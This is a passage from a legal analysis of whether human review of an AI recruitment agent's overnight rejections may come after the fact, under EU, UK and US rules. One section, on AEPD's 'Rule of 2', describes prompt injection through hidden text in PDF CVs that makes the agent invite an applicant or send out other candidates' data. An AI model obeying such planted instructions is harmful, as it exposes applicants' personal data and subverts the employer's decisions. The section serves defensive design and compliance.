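Each rejection meets the conditions of paragraph 1 because it is a decision, nobody took part in it, and it affects the candidate's access to work. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of what the rule covers. Limits that the employer sets in advance do not change this. If the agent rejects only applicants who lack a required licence, a person chose the criterion, but software alone applied it to each applicant. Sampling the rejections does not help either. If a recruiter checked 32 of the 320 before the e-mails went out, the other 288 people would still be rejected without any human involvement.

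The employer therefore needs an exception, and the contract exception is the most plausible. WP251 accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to automate shortlisting. The argument is much weaker for 400 applications, which a recruiter could read in 20 hours at three minutes each. Turki explains that, under the present law, an equally effective human alternative can count against the claim that automation was necessary.

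The other two exceptions, legal authorisation and consent, seem no easier for the employer to use. Article 14 of the AI Act does not authorise employers to reject people automatically, so the employer would have to find another law that does. This can be difficult. In the SCHUFA case, the German court doubted whether even a specific national provision on credit scores was adequate. The GDPR also requires consent to be free, and applicants have little freedom to refuse if they must accept automated rejection in order to apply. Where a decision uses sensitive data, such as a disability mentioned in a CV, paragraph 4 requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

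The rejections are therefore probably unlawful, even on the first night, when the recruiter reopens the 45 applications in time. Her review reduces the harm, but the rejections still lack an exception that would permit them. The same review was defensible as oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act, so one night's work may satisfy that article and still breach the GDPR. The same GDPR problem arises if the agent sends rejections without approval and a recruiter approves only the invitations.

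If an exception did apply, the 09:00 review could serve as the safeguard that paragraph 3 requires, under certain conditions. Paragraph 3 sets no deadline, but it requires "suitable measures", and a right to contest a rejection is of little use once the places are filled. On the first night candidates have until Friday, but on the second they have lost their chance by 08:30, so the employer would have to keep some places back or postpone the interviews until it had dealt with objections. Reading the log is also not enough, because each candidate must be able to put her own case and receive an answer.

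She can do so only if she knows that an agent rejected her and roughly why. Controllers that make such decisions must disclose that they do so and give meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that this information includes the procedure and principles actually applied, according to Shoosmiths. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam court rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold information needed to explain a decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

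It is less clear what the human must do with an objection. Shoosmiths asks whether a person has to decide the case afresh, or whether correcting the parameters and rerunning the software would be enough. If the recruiter deletes the agent's rule against foreign degrees and has the agent reassess the 45 applicants, a person has intervened, but software has again decided about each applicant. The employer takes less legal risk if a colleague reads the applications.

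The simplest way to comply is to move the existing review to before the e-mails are sent, rather than add another. The agent could score and sort the applications overnight, then hold all 320 e-mails until the recruiter had reviewed each full application and its proposed result. If she spent an eight-hour day on them, she would have 90 seconds for each. That may be enough time to confirm that a licence is missing, but it is hardly enough to compare two candidates' careers.

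### The British alternative

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened the rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. All of the Act's data protection provisions are now in force, according to *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, an overview by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator.

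Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement "in the taking of the decision". This wording ties human involvement more closely to the moment of decision than the EU text does. In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 findings on recruitment, the ICO asks whether a person can exercise real influence before the employer applies the decision, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. The recruiter at 09:00 fails this test because the employer has already applied the decision by then.

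Older ICO guidance, quoted by Shoosmiths, seems to contradict this because it recommends that human involvement come "after the automated decision has taken place". The two statements are consistent if "automated decision" in the older guidance means the software's output. Human involvement counts when it comes after the output, so that the person responds to a particular result rather than only choosing the inputs, but before the output is applied, while the person can still stop the e-mail. The recruitment agent's design leaves almost no time between output and application.

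Most employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, but the regulator found that many were making solely automated ones. In its case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager's training says to review all of them, but the manager concentrates on the green candidates and barely glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button to reject them. Successful candidates may therefore receive a human decision while unsuccessful ones in the same process do not. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

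The findings are also relevant to limits set in advance. People do not take part in a scoring model's decisions by configuring it, because they do that work long before anyone applies for the job. The ICO acknowledges that some employers use software to filter applicants by specific, predetermined criteria, but does not say that this counts as human involvement.

The consequences of failing the test are milder than in the EU. Only decisions that use sensitive data must still fit one of the old exceptions. For other decisions, an employer can rely on almost any ordinary legal basis for processing data, including its legitimate interests, if it applies the safeguards in Article 22C. These include the chance to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A British employer could therefore let the agent send rejections at 02:00 and deal with objections later, as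 long as the agent did not use sensitive data. Many CVs contain such data, so the employer would need a way to keep it from the agent.

The ICO therefore says employers must either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or apply the safeguards. It has published draft guidance on the new rules for consultation. Ministers can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, so they could decide when it must happen for particular uses. The voluntary AI Playbook for government departments, which Shoosmiths summarises, is stricter. It treats sending e-mails as a possibly irreversible action and says a person must be present to review it when generative AI is involved.

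### The proposed change to the EU rule

The EU may move partly in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, an automated decision would no longer count as unnecessary merely because a human could have made it. Legislators have not adopted the proposal, which is separate from the law that postponed Article 14 of the AI Act.

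In a study for the European Trade Union Institute that Turki describes, Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec applied the proposed amendment to past cases and concluded that Uber would have had a stronger defence. It could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers even if people could have done the work. The recruitment employer could similarly argue that the time needed to read 400 applications no longer mattered. If that argument succeeded, the morning review would become the safeguard that made the arrangement lawful. The review would still not count as involvement in the decision, because the amendment changes the test of necessity, not the meaning of "solely".

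The package could also make such reviews harder to obtain. The Commission wants to let controllers resist people's requests for their personal data when the purpose is something other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The Uber and Ola drivers relied on such requests to learn how the companies' systems had treated them. The change would impede similar requests, including those from a rejected applicant who suspected a pattern.

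National governments appear to have turned against the change to Article 22. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the change seemed to have been dropped from the first compromise text in the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate. But the Council's presidency had produced five such texts by June, according to *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The Council announced its final position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* lists no change to Article 22 among the main points of that position, which is consistent with EDRi's finding but doesn't confirm it.

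*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament has not yet taken a position and is expected to do so in February 2027. The two institutions can begin negotiating only after that, and they could still restore the Commission's wording. Until a new text applies, the employer must justify its overnight rejections under the current Article 22.

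## What regulators and standards bodies say about AI agents

No European or British authority has yet given a binding answer on whether a person may check an agent's work only after the fact. Several have written about timing since September 2025, in guidance, drafts and advice of differing weight, and most want a person to act before an agent does something serious or irreversible. Only the ICO says explicitly that human involvement comes too late once an organisation has applied the decision, and it says so in a draft about data protection law. AESIA's non-binding guide, described above, is still the closest thing to an official answer on Article 14 of the AI Act. In it, AESIA recognises later reversal but prefers earlier control for high-risk uses.

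### Spain's guidance on agents

The most detailed document is AEPD's 71-page *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026). AEPD enforces the GDPR in Spain, so a Spanish employer has good reason to follow its advice, but the guidance adds no duties to those in the GDPR. AEPD presents most of the measures as options and warns against accumulating them without evidence that they work, which it calls "security theatre".

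The AEPD treats an agent as a means that the employer chooses, like any other software. The employer must decide how much autonomy to give the agent for each task, justify that decision with evidence and document it.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to every use of an agent. AEPD gives the example of an agent that looks for events online and sends employees summaries that match their declared interests. If an agent makes decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, the employer needs one of the exceptions described in the previous section. AEPD adds that actions outside Article 22 can also harm people. For instance, an agent that sends information by e-mail may expose personal data even if it makes no decisions about people.

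#### Actions that need approval

AEPD says that whoever designs the process should define points at which the agent needs a person's approval, especially before sensitive actions. It suggests four kinds:

- **High-impact actions**, such as editing sensitive data, taking final decisions in fields like healthcare or law, or doing anything that may create legal liability.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting data, making payments or sending communications.
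- **Unusual behaviour**, as when an agent opens a database outside its task or picks a delivery route twice the median length.
- **Actions beyond a user's own limits**, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The 320 rejections are communications, so they fall into the second group. Many also belong in the first, because a discriminatory rejection can make the employer liable. Read literally, the list also covers a harmless e-mail acknowledging an application. But AEPD lets the organisation adjust the agent's autonomy to the risk, from independent execution when the risk is low to mandatory human intervention when it is high. The agent could reasonably send acknowledgements overnight and hold the rejections for human review.

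When supervision is necessary, the AEPD wants experts to validate, refine or override the agent's decisions "before they have a real impact". For automated processes that greatly affect people's rights, it suggests that two people check the decisions separately, much as Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires for remote biometric identification.

#### The Rule of 2

AEPD also borrows a test from computer security, the "Rule of 2", which began in 2021 as a rule for browser software and which others have since adapted to agents. An agent may have two of the following properties, with precautions, but not all three: it processes input that nobody controls, it can reach sensitive information, and it acts automatically. AEPD's example of a forbidden combination is an agent that receives e-mails from anyone, has unrestricted access to sensitive files and sends replies by itself.

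The recruitment agent looks very similar. Strangers send it their CVs, it handles the personal data of 400 people, and it e-mails them without asking for approval. AEPD describes attacks that hide instructions in a PDF, or in white text on a white background, where a human reader misses them but the agent obeys them. An applicant could use this trick to make the agent invite her or send her the other candidates' details.

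The employer cannot easily remove either of the first two properties, because the agent's job is to read strangers' CVs, so the remaining option is to restrict the third. When uncontrolled input can lead an agent to sensitive information, the rule allows automatic actions with effects inside or outside the organisation only if a person supervises them. AEPD doesn't specify that the person must approve these actions in advance. But a recruiter who reads the log at 09:00 cannot recall data that left at 02:00, so only control before sending would stop this attack.

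The rule has limited legal weight. The AEPD presents it as a simplified minimum focused on cybersecurity and as a starting point for analysis. An agent could comply with the rule and still unlawfully reject foreign graduates.

#### What may wait until later

AEPD tells organisations to assess whether they need a way to undo certain actions, but does not list which actions must be reversible. It mentions an agent that can modify personal data. If the recruitment agent overwrites an applicant's qualifications, for example, a recruiter can restore them the next morning as long as the system has kept the earlier version. AEPD puts permanent deletion on its list of actions for prior approval. It thus separates reversible from irreversible actions, roughly as Wojdyło does.

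Later checks depend on records. AEPD recommends logging the information used in each step of the agent's reasoning, where it came from and which outside services received it. To repeat a decision, an organisation also needs the agent's configuration, the data passed between steps and the settings that govern randomness. The recruiter may need all these records at 09:00, because running the same CV through the agent again could produce a different result. Without them, she can reassess the applicant but may be unable to find out why the agent rejected the application.

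The same variability affects limits set in advance. AEPD warns that testing an agent before use becomes unreliable, because the same input can lead to very different actions over time. An employer that tested its agent on last year's applications would still have to monitor it as it handles this year's.

Logs also raise a data protection problem, since they hold information about applicants and the recruiters who use the system. AEPD suggests that shared components, such as the language model, store almost no content, and that the organisation record the content separately for each task and delete it after a fixed period. An employer that relies on morning review must therefore keep this content long enough for applicants to object. The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs may also apply.

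AEPD recommends automatic monitoring for the hours when nobody is watching. Software can hand control to a person when it detects high risk, uncertainty or an anomaly. "Circuit breakers" can halt the agent if it gets stuck in an endless loop, accesses data on a mass scale or tries to send out information in bulk. AEPD thinks the supervision of automated processes should be at least as automated as the processes themselves, and it calls for regular audits of whether the human part of that supervision works.

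The guidance does not settle how soon somebody must read the log, or whether reading it can count as involvement in the agent's decisions. It also does not address a recruiter who approves all 320 rejections with one click. But the AEPD expects reviewers to have enough time for *each* decision, which makes that kind of approval hard to defend.

### The EDPS on whether systems hand over control

The EDPS TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, published on 23 September 2025, covers automated decisions in general. The EDPS accepts audits after a decision as one useful stage of oversight but considers that real-time control may be the most consequential.

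According to *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, automated systems do not reliably hand over to humans in unusual situations, because most cannot accurately judge their own limits or the complexity of the real world. This bears directly on agents that work alone. The summary adds that systems can go beyond their intended function unless safeguards prevent it.

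Both points weaken the case for letting the recruitment agent decide when to wake somebody. An agent that has wrongly learned to treat foreign degrees as worthless may not be uncertain about any of the 45 applicants, in which case a trigger based on its uncertainty would never go off. A separate program that counts rejections by type of degree would not depend on the agent's judgement. AEPD's proposals for automatic monitoring and circuit breakers allow for such a program.

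The EDPS also says that operators must have enough information to evaluate decisions and be able to intervene and override them "when necessary" without fear of repercussions, according to the summary in Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025). This favours building in the means to intervene, but "when necessary" leaves unclear whether an employer must have someone on duty at 02:00.

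In its May 2026 checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) says that processing likely to create a high risk for people needs more formal, robust and "fail-safe" oversight, while lower-risk processing may justify something lighter. Prior approval is fail-safe in the ordinary sense, unlike a stop button, because the system cannot act until a person approves.

Neither the EDPS's TechDispatch nor its checklist binds a private employer. The TechDispatch contains no legal interpretation, and the EDPS addresses the checklist to EU institutions, although DLA Piper considers it useful to companies preparing for the AI Act. An EU agency that used the recruitment agent would have more reason to follow both documents, because the EDPS supervises EU agencies.

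### British regulators

The ICO is much more definite about timing. Its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of the draft guidance of 31 March on automated decision-making (ADM), states that an organisation must ensure that human involvement "comes before you apply the decision to a person", while someone can still change the result. This extends the ICO's earlier approach for recruitment to all sectors.

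One of the ICO's examples is close to review after the fact. A bank's software profiles customers and decides in real time whether to offer them a higher credit limit. Nobody looks at an individual case unless the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO concludes that the decision lacks meaningful human involvement, so a review on request does not change how the ICO classifies the original decision. In another example, an automatic clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO accepts that this decision has meaningful human involvement.

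The draft also rules out ad hoc spot checks as a substitute, because unchecked decisions still have no human involvement. The same objection applies to the recruiter described above, who samples 32 of the 320 rejections.

#### When a human has already made the decision

The ICO does not treat software as taking a decision if the software only applies a simple rule that a human has already set. For example, a business that accepts only certain payment cards has made its decision beforehand, and the card machine carries it out. The ICO contrasts this with a lettings platform whose software weighs a person's letting history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour. That software makes a judgement about the person, so the ICO treats the result as a decision.

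An employer could argue that it made the decision itself if its software rejects everyone who ticks "no" to "Do you hold a forklift licence?" on the application form. The argument is weaker if the agent has to work out from a CV whether a foreign licence is equivalent, because the agent is then evaluating information about the applicant. The argument fails for the 45 graduates, because no person set a rule against foreign degrees.

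This could give advance limits an effect in Britain that they do not appear to have in EU law, as discussed in the previous section. But the exception is narrow, because the ICO does not count merely designing or building a system as involvement. Someone who writes an agent's general instructions is more like a system's designer than the business choosing its payment cards.

British law may still permit solely automated rejections, as described above, with the 09:00 review as one of the safeguards.

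#### Work that deals specifically with agents

The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of a January 2026 report, mentions agents that may buy things up to a set price and must ask permission to spend more, and others that let a person watch them navigate a browser. It also notes that organisations can already review what an agent does "either in real time or retrospectively".

The ICO makes that last remark while discussing accountability, meaning an organisation's ability to trace how it used personal data. It does not say there that retrospective review counts as taking part in a decision. When it discusses automated decisions, it says only that organisations need to consider how people can intervene meaningfully.

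The regulator is also worried about harm that occurs between reviews. If an organisation reduces oversight, deliberately or gradually, that harm may last longer before anyone notices and corrects it. Agents take many actions and decisions to reach a goal, which can leave people fewer chances to step in. The ICO is unsure whether organisations can effectively monitor growing numbers of agents, and thinks organisations may come to rely on other agents for supervision. It suggests that a separate system might read the logs and intervene as needed. In the recruitment example, such a system could hold the e-mails at 02:01 and leave the recruiter to sort out the problem at 09:00.

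The ICO's report leaves regulatory expectations about agents to a later code of practice, and Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* likewise describes the report as preliminary. In a plan published on 29 May, the ICO (2026) promised dedicated guidance on agents during 2026/27.

The draft guidance on automated decisions is further along, but its wording could still change. *What new ICO and CMA guidance means for the future* (Gray and Lethaby, 2026) gives 29 May as the end of the consultation. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected the final text later in 2026. The guidance will inform the statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

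Other British regulators have concentrated on who is responsible. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority published guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents. The same month, the authorities for competition, financial services, data protection and communications issued a joint paper on agents. The common message of these documents, according to the news site TechRound, is that most existing rules already apply to agents and that a business is responsible for what its agent does as it would be for an employee's actions. The employer therefore cannot avoid responsibility for the 02:00 e-mails just because no employee sent them, but this principle does not establish when an employee has to review them.

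### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission has written about agents mainly to explain which AI systems are high-risk. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, contain a general rule that human involvement does not affect whether an Annex III use makes a system high-risk. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and having a person in the process does not change that purpose.

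This is broader than the version of the rule discussed earlier, which concerned a person who cannot overturn the output. Under the draft, the agent stays high-risk even if a recruiter is added who can reverse every rejection. The rule therefore doesn't support treating the power to overturn as the dividing line. It also doesn't show which recruiter would satisfy Article 14, because the Commission treats human oversight as a duty the provider has once the system is high-risk.

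When a provider claims an exemption, human involvement may help show that the software does only narrow procedural or preparatory work, such as sorting university applications by level of study. But a provider cannot obtain the exemption simply by requiring a human to take part, and a system that profiles people never qualifies.

#### What the draft adds on agents

If a company divided the recruitment agent into one module that reads CVs, another that scores them and a third that sends e-mails, the Commission would assess the modules together, even if the company argued that the first and third were harmless. They count as one high-risk system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The draft expressly applies this rule to agents that work through linked actions.

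The supplier of a general office agent could not easily avoid Article 14's human oversight requirements through its terms of service. If it presents the product as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the product's intended purpose. Excluding recruitment in the terms would not be enough if the supplier's own examples showed the agent sorting job applicants. More suppliers of agents may therefore have to comply with Article 14 than intend to.

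Under the draft, a high-risk system must meet the requirements when the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, even if nobody is using it yet. The supplier of the recruitment agent must therefore have its oversight measures ready by then, rather than waiting to see which employers run the agent at night. This timing rule does not determine whether those measures must include live intervention.

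One of the exemptions lets software compare decisions people have already made with earlier ones and flag inconsistencies, but the software may not replace or influence those decisions "without proper human review". The European Commission says this review must be meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer considers the software's result together with the elements behind the original assessment, and the software must provide information about the discrepancy as well as a flag. If the Commission applied the same standard to the recruiter's work at 09:00, a list of names and scores would not be enough, and she would need the applications and the agent's reasons. The comparison is only an analogy, because in the exempted case a person made the first decision and the software checked it.

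#### Status, and what is still missing

The draft guidelines are not binding, and the Commission notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In its summary, *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the consultancy Management Solutions gives 23 June as the end of the consultation. The software vendor Secure Privacy gives 23 July in *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026) and expects the final version by the end of the year. The final guidelines do not seem to have appeared by early December.

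Even the final text will leave the timing question open, because it covers only classification. In the general part of the draft, the European Commission promises separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. Those guidelines would be the natural place to explain when a person must be able to act under Article 14.

Until then, the Commission's direct answer on agents, which it calls preliminary, is still that the ordinary rules apply to them. The oversight requirements for agents therefore depend on the disputed wording of Article 14. Providers that are unsure whether their system is high-risk can ask the AI Act Service Desk or their national authority, but the Service Desk's answer would not bind a court.

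### The unfinished standard on human oversight

A technical standard could have more legal effect than any of these documents. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are preparing standards for high-risk AI at the Commission's request. One draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

If a final standard appears in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard, the Act presumes that systems conforming to it meet the corresponding requirements. The software company would not have to prove independently that its agent satisfies Article 14, and an authority that disagreed would have to rebut the presumption. If the standard accepted next-day review for fully reversible decisions, a provider that followed it would have a strong defence, even though the Act never mentions next-day review.

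The presumption would not cover everything the employer does. An employer could use a product that meets the standard and still breach Article 26 by assigning nobody competent to oversee it. The presumption also would not make a solely automated rejection lawful under the GDPR.

Nobody can yet rely on that presumption for human oversight. The European Parliament's research service reports in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, updated on 21 October 2026, that the Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still under development. Companies can use drafts to prepare, but the treatment of agents and any rule on the timing of oversight could change until the text is final.

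### The Commission's advisers and Singapore

The most recent European document is the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November 2026 from two groups that advise the Commission, one on science and one on ethics. It recommends stricter testing, closer human supervision and effective protections for "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments", while lower-risk applications may advance more quickly.

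The word "or" matters because, if autonomy is a separate reason for stronger oversight, an employer cannot justify leaving its agent unsupervised merely by showing that it can reopen applications in the morning. The recruitment agent arguably falls into all three groups on the night it gives away the interview places. But the advisers' recommendation does not specify when somebody must act, and their statement has no legal force.

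They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them. This would help with a weakness of the residual-risk approach, which leaves the provider to judge whether later review is enough.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has written a framework specifically for AI agents, whereas the AI Act applies its general rules to them. AEPD names the framework as an example of those that can help organisations adapt their governance. An employer in the EU may find it useful for that purpose, but only a European harmonised standard can create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

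### How the documents compare on timing

The documents differ mainly in whether they address a person's involvement in a decision or the control of risk. The ICO takes the first approach and sets a fixed cut-off for involvement, which is when the organisation applies the decision. AEPD, the EDPS and the Commission's advisers take the second and let the controls vary with the risk. AEPD and the advisers treat actions that are hard to reverse as a reason for more control. Under either approach, the agent could read and sort applications overnight, but sending 320 rejections before anyone has seen them would go against AEPD's recommendation and fail the ICO's test of involvement. None of the documents sets a deadline for review after the fact.

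| Document | Status | Before or during the agent's work | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEPD, guidance on agents | Non-binding, February 2026 | Approval for high-impact, irreversible or unusual actions; automatic monitoring | Logs, audits and reversal of some actions |
| EDPS, TechDispatch | No legal interpretation, September 2025 | Power to intervene and override; real-time control potentially most consequential | Audits can help |
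| EDPS, checklist | For EU institutions, May 2026 | Fail-safe oversight where the risk is high | No fixed rule |
| ICO, automated decisions | Draft, March 2026 | A person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision | Too late to count as involvement, but can serve as a safeguard |
| ICO, report on agents | Early views, January 2026 | Permission thresholds and live viewing as options | Retrospective review as a tool of accountability |
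| European Commission, classification | Draft, May 2026 | Requirements met before sale; no rule on live intervention | No rule |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft standard | No final text | No final text |
| Ethics Advice Mechanism, joint statement | Advice, November 2026 | Stronger oversight for high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses | Incident reporting and learning from failures |

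## Laws that state when the human must act

EU laws on securities trading, air passengers and platform work specify when a person must act, as do new rules in California and Colorado. Article 14 of the AI Act is less definite about timing. Lawyers use such comparisons when a text is unclear. If EU legislators write "in real time" when they want someone watching, they may have left those words out of Article 14 deliberately. But when they accept a later check, they tend to state that too, and Article 14 contains no such statement.

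### A person on duty while the software trades

The EU requires people to monitor trading software live, even though it can place and cancel orders far faster than anyone can read them. Under Article 16 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), an investment firm must monitor its algorithmic trading in real time "during the hours it is sending orders to trading venues". This wording avoids the ambiguity of "in use" in the AI Act because it specifies the hours.

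The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that doesn't answer to that trader must both do the monitoring. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. A companion EU regulation for trading venues states that, to be effective, an alert must be as close to instantaneous as technically possible. The staff must respond "in a timely manner", with no deadline in seconds, and the firm must take remedial action as soon as possible.

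Article 12 adds a "kill functionality", which lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, but not trades that have already gone through. The firm must also have a policy on using the kill function, and its compliance staff must be able to reach someone with access to it at all times. The AI Act has no equivalent, a gap Perez noticed when he asked who may order a suspension.

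The regulation relies on limits that people set beforehand to control individual orders, because nobody can catch a single bad order in five seconds. Before deployment, the firm must cap the price, value and number of orders. Automatic controls then block orders outside the set parameters. If a strategy repeats itself a set number of times, the system must shut itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The regulation requires prior approval of a particular order only in exceptional cases, when the firm wants to submit an order that its own controls have blocked.

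The regulation requires review after the fact in addition to live monitoring. Surveillance software must be able to replay past orders and flag possible market manipulation by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process is manual. The firm must also validate its systems every year. These checks look for problems that are hard to see live.

An employer under similar rules would need somebody on duty at 02:00, and the agent would stop after, say, 20 consecutive rejections and stay off until that person restarted it. The 09:00 review would remain as one control among several. If the agent could send all 320 e-mails in four seconds, an alert that took five seconds would come too late, and only the automatic stop would help. The automatic stop partly answers the objection about speed that Gardhouse and colleagues raise. The Commission addressed the same difficulty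 in trading by combining human monitoring with automatic limits.

The regulation has applied since January 2018. In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, issued a non-binding briefing to help national authorities supervise algorithmic trading, including trading that uses AI (ESMA, 2026). Linklaters' *ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* describes the briefing as applying the regulation's existing testing requirements, so supervisors have kept these rules despite the arrival of AI.

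### A human decision before anyone is affected

EU law on air passenger data fixes the order of the steps rather than a number of seconds. Under the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive of 2016, airlines send booking data to a national unit, whose software compares the data with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. According to European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*, Articles 6(5) and 6(6) require someone to review every positive match individually by non-automated means. The unit may pass a match to the police or another authority only after that review. Article 7(6) then bars the authority from basing a decision that seriously affects the passenger on automated processing alone.

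The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the Directive but read it narrowly in case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a challenge brought by the Belgian human rights organisation of that name. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), respect for fundamental rights requires that the powers under the Directive be limited to what is strictly necessary.

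The Court required more than the presence of a reviewer. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, reports that member states must set clear, precise and objective criteria for officials to use when checking a match. People must also be able to decide, with full knowledge of the relevant facts, whether to go to court. Under the judgment, officials must hold back a match if their review gives them no reasonable suspicion, and authorities must prefer the human reviewer's result to the software's.

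The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria without human intervention. If nobody can understand why the software produced a match, it is hard for the reviewer to check the match or for the passenger to contest it. A recruiter who holds the agent's 320 rejections until morning has the same problem if she cannot find out why the agent proposed them.

According to the judgment, human review in 2018 and 2019 showed that the software had been wrong about at least five of every six people it identified. If officials had acted before reviewing the results, most of the people affected would have been flagged by mistake. The Directive is still in force, and national authorities must apply it as the Court interpreted it.

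The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, applies a similar rule to drivers, couriers and others who find work through an app. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate such a person's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being". Software may still flag a driver for suspected fraud, but because the rule covers restrictions and suspensions, a platform cannot block the account automatically and have an employee review the case the next day.

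The Amsterdam ruling against Uber depended on the review before permanent deactivation. The Directive goes further by requiring a human decision for the temporary block as well. It doesn't define how much thought the human must give that decision, so courts will probably have to decide again whether a review was only symbolic.

### Review afterwards in EU law

The Platform Work Directive also provides for two kinds of later review. Article 10(1) requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives taking part, how individual automated decisions affect the people who work through the platform. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which may mean changing or abandoning the system. Such an evaluation would expose the agent's treatment of foreign degrees, though possibly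 not until two years after it began.

Article 11 lets a worker ask for an explanation of an automated decision and then for a human review of it. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks of the request, correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights, and offer compensation if correction is no longer possible. If it blocks an account, it must give written reasons no later than the day the block takes effect.

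These rights cover more decisions than Article 10(5) does. For example, a platform may let software allocate jobs without a person approving each allocation, and the worker can ask for review later. For suspensions, a person must make the decision beforehand, and the worker also has a right to have it reviewed.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write all this into national law, and it isn't yet clear how many did. Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) was tracking their progress in late April. An undated overview by the law firm CMS, *From gig to guarantee*, reported that Hungary had taken no steps, and *A window of opportunity at risk* treated Germany's legislation as still to come. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, wrote before the deadline that countries might implement the rules differently. A directive does not by itself impose duties on a private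 company, so until national law changes, a driver in a late country has to rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR and existing employment law.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, allows human review to happen even later. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, the user has at least six months to complain. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The original removal can be fully automatic, and Article 17 requires the platform to tell the user whether it used automated means. A person may therefore first consider the case months after the removal, and only if someone complains.

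This is the clearest example in EU law of a legislature requiring human review only after the fact. A platform can usually restore a deleted post, although restoring an election message after the vote is of little use. The volume of posts also makes it impractical for a human to decide each case beforehand.

Under the two laws, a driver is entitled to a human decision before their account is suspended, while a social media user may have to wait until afterwards for one. A likely reason is that the driver loses income as soon as the account is blocked. A rejected job applicant falls between the two, since she loses only a chance of income, and whether she can get it back depends on whether the job is still open.

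### California, Colorado and South Korea

California's rules on automated decision-making technology take effect on 1 January 2027. The state's privacy agency and its Office of Administrative Law have given them final approval, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. The rules apply only if a business makes a significant decision "without human involvement", a definition quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that, for a human to count as involved, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

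If nobody is involved in that way, the business can choose to offer a human before the decision, by letting people opt out of the software and use another process, or afterwards, by letting them appeal to someone who can overturn it. The recruiter's 09:00 review would most naturally count as part of the appeal, because the wording ties human involvement to making the decision, much as the British provisions do, and the agent has already made it by 09:00.

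Zweifel-Keegan reports an exception for hiring. A business does not have to offer the opt-out or the appeal if it uses the software only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An agent that rejects everyone with a foreign degree may well fail that condition, but the employer would have to discover the pattern to know.

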